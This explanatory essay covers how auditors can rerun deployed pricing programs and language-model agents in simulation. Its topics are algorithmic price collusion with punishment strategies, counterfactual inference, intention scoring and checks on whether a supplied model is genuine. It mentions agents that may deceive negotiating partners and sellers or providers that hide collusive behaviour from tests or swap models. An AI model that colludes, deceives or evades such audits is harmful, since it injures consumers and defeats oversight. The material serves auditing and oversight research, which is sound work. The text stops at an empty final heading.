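# Can rerunning a deployed agent in simulation show how it behaved strategically in the field?

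## What a rerun is and why auditors want one

Many sellers now leave pricing to a program that reads market data, posts a price, records the sales that follow and adjusts. Suppose two online booksellers with the same titles each install such a program, and neither manager knows about the other's. Profits dip for a while, then prices climb and settle well above their old level, which pleases both managers. Harrington (2018) opens *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* with a story much like this one and asks whether anybody in it has broken the law.

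Now suppose a competition authority notices the high prices and obtains one of the two programs, along with its logs. The authority wants to know why the program kept its price up. The program may have learned that the other seller retaliates against price cuts. Or it may have learned badly, and hardly ever tried the lower prices that would have earned it more. The sales record can look the same in both cases, because neither seller cut its price.

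So the authority might run the program again in a simulation, cut the rival's price there, and watch how the program responds. A rerun means running an agent again after the event, by any method. Auditors could also rerun a trading program that may have manipulated a market, or a language-model agent that may have deceived the other side in a negotiation. Pricing is the easiest case to start with because economists already have exact definitions of what the authority is looking for.

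### Policies, rivals and two reference prices

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities of actions. The policy keeps changing while the agent learns. When learning is switched off, the policy is frozen, and the same input always gives the same action or the same probabilities. A rival is any other decision-maker whose actions affect the agent's results and who may respond to the agent. In this case, the rival is the other bookseller's program. The history is everything that has happened so far that the next choice may depend on. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random draws, so a second run with the same seed can repeat them.

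Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, also called the Nash price, each seller is doing the best it can in a single round, given what the other charges. This price can be above cost. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both shops would charge.

Harrington illustrates the difference between them with a game of two prices. Each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. In a single round, the low price earns more whatever the other seller does. But suppose the game continues indefinitely and both sellers follow this rule: charge the high price until somebody cuts, then charge the low price for T rounds, then return to the high price. A seller that cuts gains 4 − 3 = 1 immediately and loses 3 − 2 = 1 in each of the T punishment rounds, so cutting is unprofitable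 when T is greater than 1. With T = 2, a seller that holds its price earns 9 over three rounds, while one that cuts earns 8.

This kind of conduct is strategic behaviour, meaning that it depends on how others have acted or will probably respond. It includes responses that never happen. When both sellers follow the rule, neither cuts its price, so the record contains no punishment. A situation is on-path if it arose in the recorded episode and off-path if it could have arisen but did not. The punishment that keeps the price high is off-path, so even an authority with a complete price record may want a rerun.

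### Replay, resampling and retraining

Replay means stepping through a recorded episode with the recorded outputs fed back in. The market data, the rival's prices and the agent's own prices stay as they were, and the agent makes no new decision. A replay could show that the bookseller's program had a rival price of 12.00 among its inputs when it posted 12.50, but not what it would have posted against a rival price of 9.00.

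Resampling restores the agent to a recorded point, with its policy and history unchanged, and lets it decide again, usually many times. A language model normally draws its output at random, so repeated restarts produce a range of choices. A frozen pricing policy that always picks its top-rated price will produce the same price every time, so the auditor learns more by changing one item in the history, such as the rival's last price, before rerunning the agent. This works for one period, but after that someone has to supply the rival's replies.

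Retraining repeats the learning process that produced the agent, in the hope of getting the same agent. The learning program and its settings stay fixed, as do the training data and the seed if the records survive. The policy is an output of the rerun. An authority would retrain the agent if it had the learning program but no copy of the policy from the dates under suspicion.

### A market with 15 prices

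A good deal of the evidence on rerunning pricing agents comes from one small simulated market, the setting of Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt it and give its parameters. Two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, choose their prices at the same moment from a list of 15 that runs from 1.43 to 1.97. Customers divide between the two sellers and buying nothing, according to a formula that economists call logit demand. For seller 1 it reads:

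q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here q₁ is the share of customers who buy from seller 1, and p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The appeal of each product is a = 2, and the appeal of buying nothing is a₀ = 0. μ = 0.25 sets how sensitive customers are to price, with a smaller μ making them more sensitive. Seller 1's profit for the period is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

With these numbers, each seller earns roughly 0.22 a period at the competitive price of about 1.473 and 0.34 at the monopoly price of about 1.925. If one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.925, the first takes 62 per cent of the customers and earns 0.41, while the other earns 0.20. As in the two-price game, a seller can gain by undercutting a rival that keeps its price high.

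Each agent takes last period's two prices as its input, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible inputs, or states. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each state. After each period the agent updates only the entry for the state it was in and the price it posted. That entry moves 15 per cent of the way towards a new estimate, which is the profit just earned plus 0.95 times the highest entry for the next state. The agent usually posts the price with the highest entry, but occasionally posts a random one, less and less often as training goes on. Neither agent has any description of the other, which enters the calculation only as last period's price. When training ends, the experimenters freeze the table, and the policy is then to post the price with the highest entry in each state.

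To compare results, researchers use a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents, whose prices settled at 1.775 on average. That is about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price of 1.473 to the monopoly price of 1.925 (0.302 / 0.452 ≈ 0.668).

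The index measures how high prices are but doesn't identify what keeps them high. Calvano and colleagues attributed the high prices to collusive strategies, with a finite phase of punishment and then a gradual return to cooperation. They relied on an impulse-response test, in which the experimenter forces one agent to change its price for one period and records how both react. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the reaction but reject that explanation. Both teams had much more to work with than an authority that has one program and some logs. They had every entry in both agents' tables and could rerun the agents as often as they liked, and they still disagree about the mechanism.

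### Harrington's proposal

By Harrington's definition, firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high-price outcome and punish it for departing. High prices alone are not collusion, because a regulation might cause them or a single seller might post them.

Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute against restraints of trade, American courts look for an agreement rather than for such strategies directly, and in practice they nearly always want evidence that the firms communicated. Harrington's explanation is that a manager's strategy is in the manager's head, and market data are a poor guide to it. If one petrol station raises its price and the station opposite follows, the wholesale price may have gone up for both, or the first station may have been inviting the second to collude, and the second accepted. Economists often cannot tell which happened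 with the confidence that a court needs, so courts rely on evidence of communication. The two booksellers never communicated and never foresaw what their programs would do, and Harrington concludes that they are not liable under current law.

When a program sets prices, by contrast, an investigator can obtain the pricing rule, which exists as code and stored numbers. Harrington therefore proposes that the law prohibit certain pricing rules outright, with a breach proved either by examining the code or by feeding data into the program and monitoring the prices it produces. Examining the code works for some designs. If a program first estimates demand and then computes the best price, an expert can check whether the second step accounts for how rivals will react. A Q-learning table is also readable, at least in principle. The code of a deep neural network explains very little, and Harrington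 expects investigators to rely mostly on test inputs there.

A tester cannot conclude that a program punishes rivals just because it lowers its price after a rival's cut, since a purely competitive seller would also lower its price. In the 15-price market, the most profitable single-period reply to a rival at 1.925 is about 1.66, and to a rival at 1.473 it is 1.473. Harrington recognizes that rivals' prices have legitimate uses and does not want to ban every rule that depends on them, and instead proposes finding the suspicious properties by experiment. Researchers would train many agents in simulated markets, identify properties that appear when prices end high but not when they end competitive, and then retrain with those properties forbidden to see whether prices fall. A property is a good target if testing for it flags collusive rules much more often than competitive ones. Harrington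 suggests price matching as one candidate, and calls the practicality of the approach an open question.

### The objection

Desai and Kroll, writing in 2017 on how the law can hold algorithms to account, had already pointed to two difficulties that Harrington takes up. The first is that a tester can try only a few of the possible inputs. In the two-seller, 15-price market, an authority could feed an agent all 225 states and get its entire policy. But with ten sellers, last period's prices alone would make 15¹⁰ combinations, about 577 billion, even without stock levels, costs or the day of the week. The second is that the program goes on learning, so the policy the authority seizes today may differ from the one that set last year's prices.

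Harrington replies that the tester may need to vary only the rivals' prices, across a representative sample of demand conditions, and that a policy can stay stable in the respect that matters while its details keep changing. Both replies could well be true of a particular program, but it isn't safe to assume either one.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) extend this objection in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, arguing that the inputs a regulator makes up may be very different from those the program meets in use. A seller could even hide the inputs on which collusion occurs, much as Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust while the test ran. They cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's view that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence", and they would rather audit the data that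 a program logs while it is selling.

Dijkstra's remark undercuts only half of Harrington's proposal. If a program, restarted from a state the market really reached, punishes a price cut at a cost to its own profit, the authority has found that the program can punish, even if many other inputs remain untried. If it does not punish, the authority has learned little beyond how it responds to that input. Starting from recorded states also partly answers the complaint about made-up inputs, but once the auditor changes a price, the episode is off-path and the simulation generates every later input.

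### Rivals, history and chance

How far we can trust a test of one program depends on the rivals the program faced, what had happened before, and chance. This is true even of tit-for-tat, a rule simple enough to test completely. It charges the high price in the first round and then copies the other seller's last price. In the two-price game, two test inputs are enough to show how it will respond in every later round, but not what prices the market will have. It charges the high price forever against another tit-for-tat program, but for only one round against a program that always charges the low price. Trained agents' prices also depend on their rivals. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of their agents with a rival from a different training run, most of the excess over the competitive price disappeared.

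The history can matter just as much. If two tit-for-tat programs are restarted from a round in which one charged high and the other low, they will swap prices every round, because each copies the other's last price. If both charged low in that round, they will keep charging low. An auditor who restores the right program with the wrong last price may therefore see pricing behavior that never occurred in the field.

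Chance affects both play and training. During play, one random low price, which learning programs sometimes post to explore, is enough to move the tit-for-tat pair from steady high prices into the alternating pattern. During training, chance affects which rule the program learns. Harrington describes an early two-price version of the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which they ran the same learning process 1,000 times with the same settings. In 18.3 per cent of runs the agents ended up charging the low price regardless of what had happened before, and in 43 per cent they learned to punish a price cut for a single round. An authority that retrained the bookseller's program once, with a new seed, could get either rule.

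## Stating the claim the rerun must support

Suppose the authority has the bookseller's program running in a simulation. Before it cuts the rival's price there, it needs to decide what it wants to be able to say afterwards. It might want to say any of these things about the program's conduct in March:

1. The program charged 12.50 all month.
2. In the same situation, it would nearly always charge 12.50.
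3. It follows a rule that punishes price cuts.
4. If the rival had cut its price on 10 March, the program would have cut its own price the next day.
5. It charged 12.50 in order to keep the other seller's price up.

A rerun might be used to support claims about what the agent did, how often it would do so, what rule it followed, what would have happened if somebody had acted otherwise, or what the agent intended. These claims are easy to confuse because the same run can seem to bear on all five, though it usually doesn't.

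### Conduct and frequency

Replay is enough to test the claim about what the agent did. It might show that the program sent out a price of 11.90 every day and that a price floor in the shop's website raised it to 12.50. In that case the claim is false, because the floor kept the price up. In a deception case, a language-model agent may have told a buyer that somebody else had offered 500. If the replay shows such an offer among the agent's inputs, the agent was only repeating what it had read.

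A claim about frequency needs resampling, since a single undercut shows only that the agent's probability of undercutting in that situation is above zero. If the auditor restarts the agent there 200 times and it undercuts 60 times, the estimated probability is 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.36. That result would contradict a claim that the agent nearly always undercuts. If it never undercuts in 200 restarts, the probability is very likely below 1.5 per cent. In that case, either the recorded undercut was a rare outcome, or the restored agent differs from the one in the field, perhaps only through random variation in how the machine executes it.

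The auditor also has to define "the same situation" before restarting anything. Two hundred restarts from 10 March measure what the agent does with that day's stock and rival price. To support a claim about the whole of March, the auditor needs restarts from a sample of its days.

Retraining can also produce a frequency, but that frequency describes the learning program. In the early experiment by Calvano and colleagues, for example, 43 per cent of runs ended in one-round punishment. The authority can't use that figure to work out which rule its own agent learned.

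### One record, many rules

Game theorists say that a seller in the two-price game cooperates when it charges the high price and defects when it charges the low one. Tit-for-tat copies the other seller's last price. Two other rules for this game are always-cooperate, which charges the high price whatever the other seller does, and grim trigger, which charges the high price until the other seller charges the low one, then charges the low price forever.

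If any two of these rules play each other for 100 rounds, both sellers charge the high price every round and each earns 300. Every pairing produces the same record, and running 10,000 rounds wouldn't change that. Resampling the recorded rounds doesn't help tell the rules apart, because all three choose the high price in every recorded round.

The rules differ only after a defection. Suppose the auditor restarts the agent after round 100 and controls the rival's price from then on:

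| | Round 101 | Round 102 | Round 103 | Round 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's price, set by the auditor | low | high | high | high |
| Always-cooperate | high | high | high | high |
| Tit-for-tat | high | low | high | high |
| Grim trigger | high | low | low | low |

An auditor who stopped after round 102 would know that the agent punishes a price cut, but not whether the punishment ever ends.

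We can count how many rules fit the record. A rule that looks only at the last round's two prices must specify an opening price and a reply to each of the four possible last rounds. With two prices to choose from for each of these five entries, there are 2⁵ = 32 rules. The 100 cooperative rounds reveal only the opening price and the reply to a round in which both charged the high price. The other three replies could each be either price, so 8 rules fit the record, including all three in the table. The record leaves much more open in the 15-price market. Once a pair of frozen agents has settled on one pair of prices, the record shows each agent's reply to only one of the 225 possible last rounds.

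Evidence for a claim about the rule must therefore come from off-path situations, which requires changing the agent's inputs and resampling. The claim that the program punishes price cuts fails if the restored program holds its price after a cut, or lowers it no further than a purely competitive seller would.

### What would have happened in this episode

A claim about what would have happened in March concerns not only the rule but also the customers who came that month and the luck both sellers had. The standard method, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps: infer the hidden chance events from what happened (abduction), change one thing (action), and run the episode forward with the same chance events (prediction).

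*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong without the first step. The researchers ask what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had accelerated towards a junction. In the recorded drive, a red car came out of a side street a moment later. A model that generates driving video was given only the earlier footage and the new path, and it left out the red car because nothing in that footage showed it coming. But when the researchers reran the same simulated world with the acceleration, the red car still came out.

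An auditor who restarts the market on 10 March with a fresh set of random customers makes the same mistake. If a film adaptation doubled demand on 15 March, the rerun has to include that increase. The fresh restart shows what usually follows a price cut in such conditions, which may well be all the authority needs, but it doesn't show what would have followed that March. Zhang and colleagues also limit themselves to the second or so after the car changes speed, when other drivers have little time to respond. A pricing auditor can't do that, because the rival's response is usually what the audit is meant to examine.

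### Why the probabilities do not settle it

Inferring the hidden randomness behind the agent's choice is the hard step. Suppose an agent undercuts with probability 0.3 when its rival prices high and 0.6 when its rival prices low. In the recorded episode, the rival priced high and the agent undercut. Would the agent also have undercut if the rival had priced low?

Perhaps the program draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and undercuts if U is below 0.3 when the rival is high and below 0.6 when the rival is low. The agent undercut when the rival was high, so U was below 0.3, and the agent would certainly have undercut had the rival been low. But perhaps the program makes a separate draw for each case. Then the recorded undercut gives no information about the other draw, and the probability that the agent would have undercut is 0.6. Or perhaps the program makes one draw but, when the rival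 is low, undercuts if U is above 0.4. That also happens 60 per cent of the time, but U was below 0.3, so the agent would certainly not have undercut.

The table shows how 100 typical draws divide under each assumption.

| | Undercuts in both cases | Only if rival is high | Only if rival is low | In neither case | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared draw | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30/30 = 1 |
| Separate draws | 18 | 12 | 42 | 28 | 18/30 = 0.6 |
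| Reversed draw | 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0/30 = 0 |

In every row the agent undercuts 30 times in 100 when the rival's price is high and 60 times in 100 when it is low. Mixtures of the rows give every answer in between, so the probabilities alone are consistent with any answer from 0 to 1. The auditor could resample the agent a million times against each price and still not know which row is right, because each restart shows the agent's choice against only one price. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves more generally that two mechanisms can give the same distribution of outcomes after every action but different answers about what would have happened in the same episode, so neither more data nor a better predictive model would show which mechanism is right.

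Sometimes the probabilities do narrow the answer. Suppose the agent undercuts with probability 0.9 against a high price and 0.8 against a low one. Then between 70 and 80 of every 100 draws must lead to an undercut in both cases. If the agent undercut the high price, the probability that it would also have undercut the low one is therefore between 70/90 = 0.78 and 80/90 = 0.89. A frozen policy that always posts its top-rated price has no noise, so the auditor can look up its reply to the other input. Even then, the chance events that affected the customers and the rival remain hidden.

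With software, unlike with patients or drivers, the auditor can look up U and see how the program used it, provided the code and the seed survive and the seed reproduces the same draw. But what the program would have done in another situation may depend on a seemingly minor detail of the code. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example that also works with four prices. The prices have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 in the situation that arose, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 in the alternative. The program lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and posts the price whose segment contains U. It posted price 2, so U was between 0.25 and 0.50. In the alternative, the program would have posted price 3 if the line runs in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but price 4 if it runs 1, 2, 4, 3.

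### Assumptions that pick an answer

Price 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative made price 3 less likely and left price 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition to exclude such answers, which they call counterfactual stability. The outcome can switch from one option to another only if the change multiplied the second option's probability by a larger factor than the first's.

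Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each option j it makes a separate draw u_j, evenly between 0 and 1, and then chooses the option with the highest value of

log p_j + g_j, where g_j = −log(−log u_j)

Here p_j is the probability of option j. The noise g_j follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes each option win with exactly its own probability. To answer a question about one episode, the auditor samples sets of noise values that would have led to the recorded choice, holds them fixed, replaces the old probabilities with the new ones, and sees which option wins. In the four-price example, price 2 wins again about 77 per cent of the time and price 4 wins the rest. In the undercutting example, the model gives an answer of 1, the same as the shared draw. Moving the rival's price from high to low doubles the probability of undercutting and lowers the probability of not undercutting,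 so the choice can't switch.

The answer still comes from an assumption. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data could distinguish their model from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. To show what happens when the probabilities are wrong, they simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, hid blood glucose and diabetes from the model, and used it to assess a new treatment policy. About a tenth of the patients died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. The new policy was actually much worse than the old one. Importance weighting, which estimates a new policy's results by reweighting records of an old one, was also too optimistic. In one patient they examined closely, the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. A market model that omits stock levels could mislead an auditor in a similar way.

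The auditor could instead report the range of answers from all the mechanisms that fit. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that such ranges often run from 0 to 1 without further assumptions, and that they widen over several periods. For example, if the chance that a rival holds its price is between 0.8 and 1 in each period, the chance that it holds for five periods is between 0.33 and 1.

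Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, tighten the ranges by assuming counterfactual stability and also that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the alternative. They also allow for error in the probabilities themselves, which an auditor would normally have to estimate from a limited number of runs. They warn that simply assuming the Gumbel-max model can lead to invalid conclusions. A range of 0.8 to 0.9 computed with their method would support saying that the program would probably have cut its price. A range of 0.1 to 0.9 would be too wide to justify making the claim, and a range of 0 to 0.1 would be evidence that the claim is false.

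Knowing how chance enters a particular system can allow better predictions of what would have happened than a general assumption about chance. *Counterfactual World Models* gives the example of a boat that a hidden current pushes off course. To predict where the boat would have gone on another heading, the method takes its observed position and adds the model's predicted difference in position between the two headings. In four simulated physical systems, this raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent.

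The same method could be applied to sales. Suppose the bookseller sold 45 copies at 12.50 on a day when the model predicted 30, and the model predicts 60 at 11.00. Adding the predicted difference of 30 to the actual 45 gives 75 copies at 11.00. But if the film brought in 50% more customers at any price, the right figure is 60 × 1.5 = 90. The paper lists disturbances that scale an action's effect, and abrupt jumps, among the cases where the method fails. Such jumps are common in a market where customers switch to whichever seller is a penny cheaper.

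### When the others respond

In a market, one changed price can alter everything the other sellers do afterwards. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, isolate the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents. For the bookseller, their method would compare three versions of March. In the first, the program cuts its price on 10 March and everybody responds. The second is what really happened. In the third, the program charges its actual prices, but the rival does what it would have done after the cut. The difference in outcome between the third version and the real March is the effect that passes through the rival.

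To get a single answer, they assume noise monotonicity, which means that each agent's possible actions have a ranking and a larger noise draw never leads to a lower-ranked action. They assume the same for the states of the environment. This extends the shared draw of the undercutting example to every agent and every period. They tested the assumption in a six-agent simulation whose true mechanism they knew, and found that a wrong ranking could cause large errors.

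*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to a simulated patient whom a clinician and an AI system treat together. The treatment failed, but it would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10. Of that probability, 0.374 came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 from the override's effect on the patient's condition.

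An authority would want to split the effect of a price cut in a similar way, separating customers' reactions, which are ordinary competition, from the rival's reaction, which may be the punishment the authority suspects. To compute this split, it would need the agent's policy, the rival's policy and a defensible assumption about the noise. Triantafyllou and colleagues concede that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest using ranges instead.

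### Scoring intention

Harrington defines collusion in terms of strategies, so an authority could establish it without showing that the program intended anything. Accusations of deception or manipulation, however, usually imply a purpose. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to score the evidence for a purpose, defining intention narrowly as the state of the world that the agent plans towards.

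The investigator names an outcome and uses a model of the environment to compute three probabilities of reaching it. P_max is the probability under the policy that best promotes the outcome, P_min the probability under the policy that best avoids it, and P_agent the probability under the agent's own policy. Two scores follow:

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

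Agency measures how much influence the agent had over the outcome, and the quotient measures how far it used that influence to bring the outcome about. Suppose the outcome is the market reaching the monopoly price. On 10 March the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, so agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the quotient is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. By 20 March the price is rising whatever the agent does, and the probabilities are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.87. Agency has fallen to 0.1 and the quotient to 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

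Over a whole episode, the method averages agency and also averages the quotients, weighted by agency. These two days give an average agency of 0.45 and a quotient of 0.80. In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues draw a conclusion only if average agency is at least 0.5. They then take a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence of its absence. The bookseller's program would get no verdict because its average agency is too low.

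When the record doesn't provide enough evidence, the method generates similar scenarios and includes them in the averages. The researchers call these scenarios counterfactual, but they only change the surrounding conditions and don't require anyone to infer the unobserved randomness in the original episode. In their test case, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The recorded collision gave a quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, because the car could do little to change the outcome. Adding 20 scenarios that varied the road surface, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution raised the quotient to 0.84 and agency to 0.50, just enough for a finding of intention.

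The finding was correct. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) later explains that the car's program was written to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. A cautious driver scored 0.14, which counts against a claim of intention. A reckless driver that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53 and still had no verdict after 100 scenarios.

Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that everyone involved agree on them beforehand. They should also agree on the number of scenarios, since the method keeps adding them until the averages allow a verdict or it reaches a limit, and on which policies count as comparable. In the driving case, the researchers excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is near. If an auditor similarly excluded sellers with absurdly low prices, P_min on 10 March might rise from 0.1 to 0.6. The same program's quotient would then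 fall from 0.875 to 0.67 and its agency from 0.8 to 0.3.

These probabilities all depend on the model of the environment, which must include everything relevant to the case. The method also cannot show what the agent believed. Cano Córdoba describes a car that misreads 30 on speed-limit signs as 80, so it appears to speed deliberately, but only in slow zones. He argues that for other road users this is equivalent to intentional speeding. That equivalence may be enough for a safety regulator, but a court that distinguishes a defect from purposeful behavior would need other evidence.

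The method is also harder to apply to collusion because it has only one decision-maker and treats everyone else's actions as random events with fixed probabilities. That is reasonable if the rival's policy is frozen. But a rival that was still learning would have learned to act differently against the best or worst policy, so P_max and P_min would be wrong. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave shared intentions between cooperating agents to future work, and a shared intention is roughly what people suspect when two pricing programs keep their prices high together.

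## Restoring the agent from its records

To restart the bookseller's program from the morning of 10 March, the authority needs a copy of the program as it stood then and all the data it was about to read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends records that companies should keep so that investigators can find out why an agent caused harm. These include logs of every component's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system and its settings, and information about the tools the agent used. The paper is about language-model agents, but investigators would need much the same records for a pricing program.

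| To restore | Pricing program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The Q-learning table on that day | The weights (the model's learned numbers), or the exact model version |
| Instructions | Price floors, list of allowed prices | System prompt, user's request, surrounding code |
| Memory | Last period's two prices | The conversation so far, saved notes |
| Tool outputs | Sales and stock figures | Search results, error messages |
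| Rival's conduct | The rival's price as the program read it | The rival's messages, word for word |
| Timing | When it read and posted each price | Order of messages, delays |
| Random state | Seed and number of draws already used | Seed and sampling settings |

The rerun has to use the rival's price as the agent read it, even if the agent misread it. Suppose the agent misread 12.00 as 9.00 and cut its own price in response. An auditor who fills a gap in the log from the rival's sales records will rerun the agent with 12.00, see no cut, and perhaps conclude that the company handed over the wrong agent. The rerun also has to preserve the timing of events, which determines what can count as a response. If the rival's message arrived two seconds after the agent sent its offer, the offer wasn't a reply to it, but a log that records times only to the minute might suggest that it was.

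Memory is easy to miss because it can come from an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues mention a browser agent whose screenshots may not show that somebody accepted a data-collection policy the week before. Similarly, a negotiating agent might have saved a note about the buyer's budget in February and used it in March.

Restoring the agent also means restoring the software that runs the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the model's most likely next words from being chosen. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. An investigator who ran the same weights on a server without the bug would not have seen these errors.

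If the program has kept learning since March, the auditor can rebuild its earlier table from a February backup and a complete log, because each Q-learning update is simple arithmetic. Suppose the entry for one state and price was 4.00. The program posted that price and earned 0.30, and the highest entry for the next state was 4.40. The new entry is 0.85 × 4.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 4.40) = 4.072. Repeating this for every logged period up to 10 March gives the table as it was that morning, though a missing day of sales would leave some entries wrong.

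### What outside auditors can obtain

In a joint 2019 study, the French Autorité de la concurrence and its German counterpart reviewed how they could investigate algorithms. Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs EU antitrust procedure, investigators can send written requests for information, inspect premises and interview people. The study suggests asking for source code and for log files of inputs and outputs. Because algorithms are "moving targets", it also suggests requesting an image of the company's whole code repository, including old versions. If an outside firm wrote or hosts the program, the authority can seek the evidence from that firm.

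The two authorities acknowledge that making a precise request requires knowing how the program works, which is what the authority is trying to find out, so they suggest making several requests in succession. Some records may be lost in the meantime. For example, a repository may hold every version of the code while the program overwrites its learned table in a separate database each night. For language models, Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that companies extend when an investigation needs it, and longer storage for agents with risky jobs, such as making financial decisions.

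The European Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003. One option is a separate power to order companies to preserve records, and another would let inspections cover business records wherever the company stores them. ITIF, a Washington think tank, describes both in *Comments to the European Commission on the Revision of EU Antitrust Procedures* (2025) and objects that the costs would far outweigh any benefit to the evidence. That may be right for ordinary paperwork, but no later search can recover a table that the program has overwritten, so whether there is anything to restore for a rerun could depend on an early preservation order. The Commission planned to have member states agree the new text from 2027, according to *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) from MLex, a regulatory news service. On that timetable, investigators in 2026 still have to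 rely on the old powers.

Financial regulators start with better records. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's directive on financial markets, requires high-frequency traders to store time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, and to give them to the regulator on request. Such records are good evidence of what a trading agent did, but they don't contain its policy.

A company may also refuse to let a valuable model leave its premises. Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators access to the same model version and software as in the incident, either on site or through a special interface. Either arrangement is good enough for a rerun if the auditor can set the inputs and the seed and restart the agent several hundred times.

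### Checking that it is the same agent

The company that supplies the agent may be the one under suspicion. For a frozen pricing table, the obvious check is to feed in the logged inputs and see whether the table returns the logged prices. A mismatch means something is wrong, because a frozen table has no randomness. But a perfect match is little evidence of how the agent behaves off-path. If the record covers only one of the 225 states in the 15-price market, the company could rewrite the replies to the other 224, remove every punishment, and still pass.

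The authority therefore needs evidence about the file itself. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. If the company gave the table's hash to somebody else in March, the authority can compute the hash of the table it received and compare the two.

Language-model services can go further by recording evidence of how each output was produced. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a protected part of the processor signs a statement that ties each output to the approved model and prompt, with a trusted timestamp. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider stores some of the model's intermediate results for each request, with their hashes, so that a customer can recompute part of the work and compare. Either scheme helps only if the company was running it before the episode.

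Without such preparation, an auditor can still test the supplied model against the recorded text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and a sampler picks one. Karvonen and colleagues note that most modern serving software does this by the Gumbel-max method, which adds random noise to each score. Oberst and Sontag had to assume this method for their patients, but here the software actually uses it, and the seed reproduces the noise.

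The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model on the recorded text, adds the same noise to its scores as in the original run, and checks which token the copy would have picked at each position. Suppose the copy scores "12" at 2.00 and "11" at 1.50, and the noise adds 0.05 and 0.60. The totals are 2.05 and 2.10, so the copy picks "11". If the agent wrote "12", the gap of 0.05 may be a rounding difference. Frequent gaps of 2 or 3 would suggest a different model or different settings.

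In tests on three models, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a version whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits to save memory. Detection was harder when the auditor's hardware differed from the provider's, and for one model the method then couldn't reliably detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how much noise the sampler adds. Without the seed, an auditor can measure how probable the recorded tokens were under the copy, but detecting some changes this way takes five to ten times as much text. A cheating provider can also defeat this check by adjusting the temperature.

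A mismatch doesn't prove that the provider cheated. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights, so substitutions and alterations are a concern. But *CertClaim* (2026) points out that many tests compare a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, so an honest provider that changes its deployment looks as if it had swapped the model.

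All these comparisons also depend on the log being genuine. A company could run a substitute model, save its output as the log, and hand over both, and the two would match. The authority should take the outputs from records the company can't edit, such as the prices customers paid or the messages the other side received.

### Selective replay

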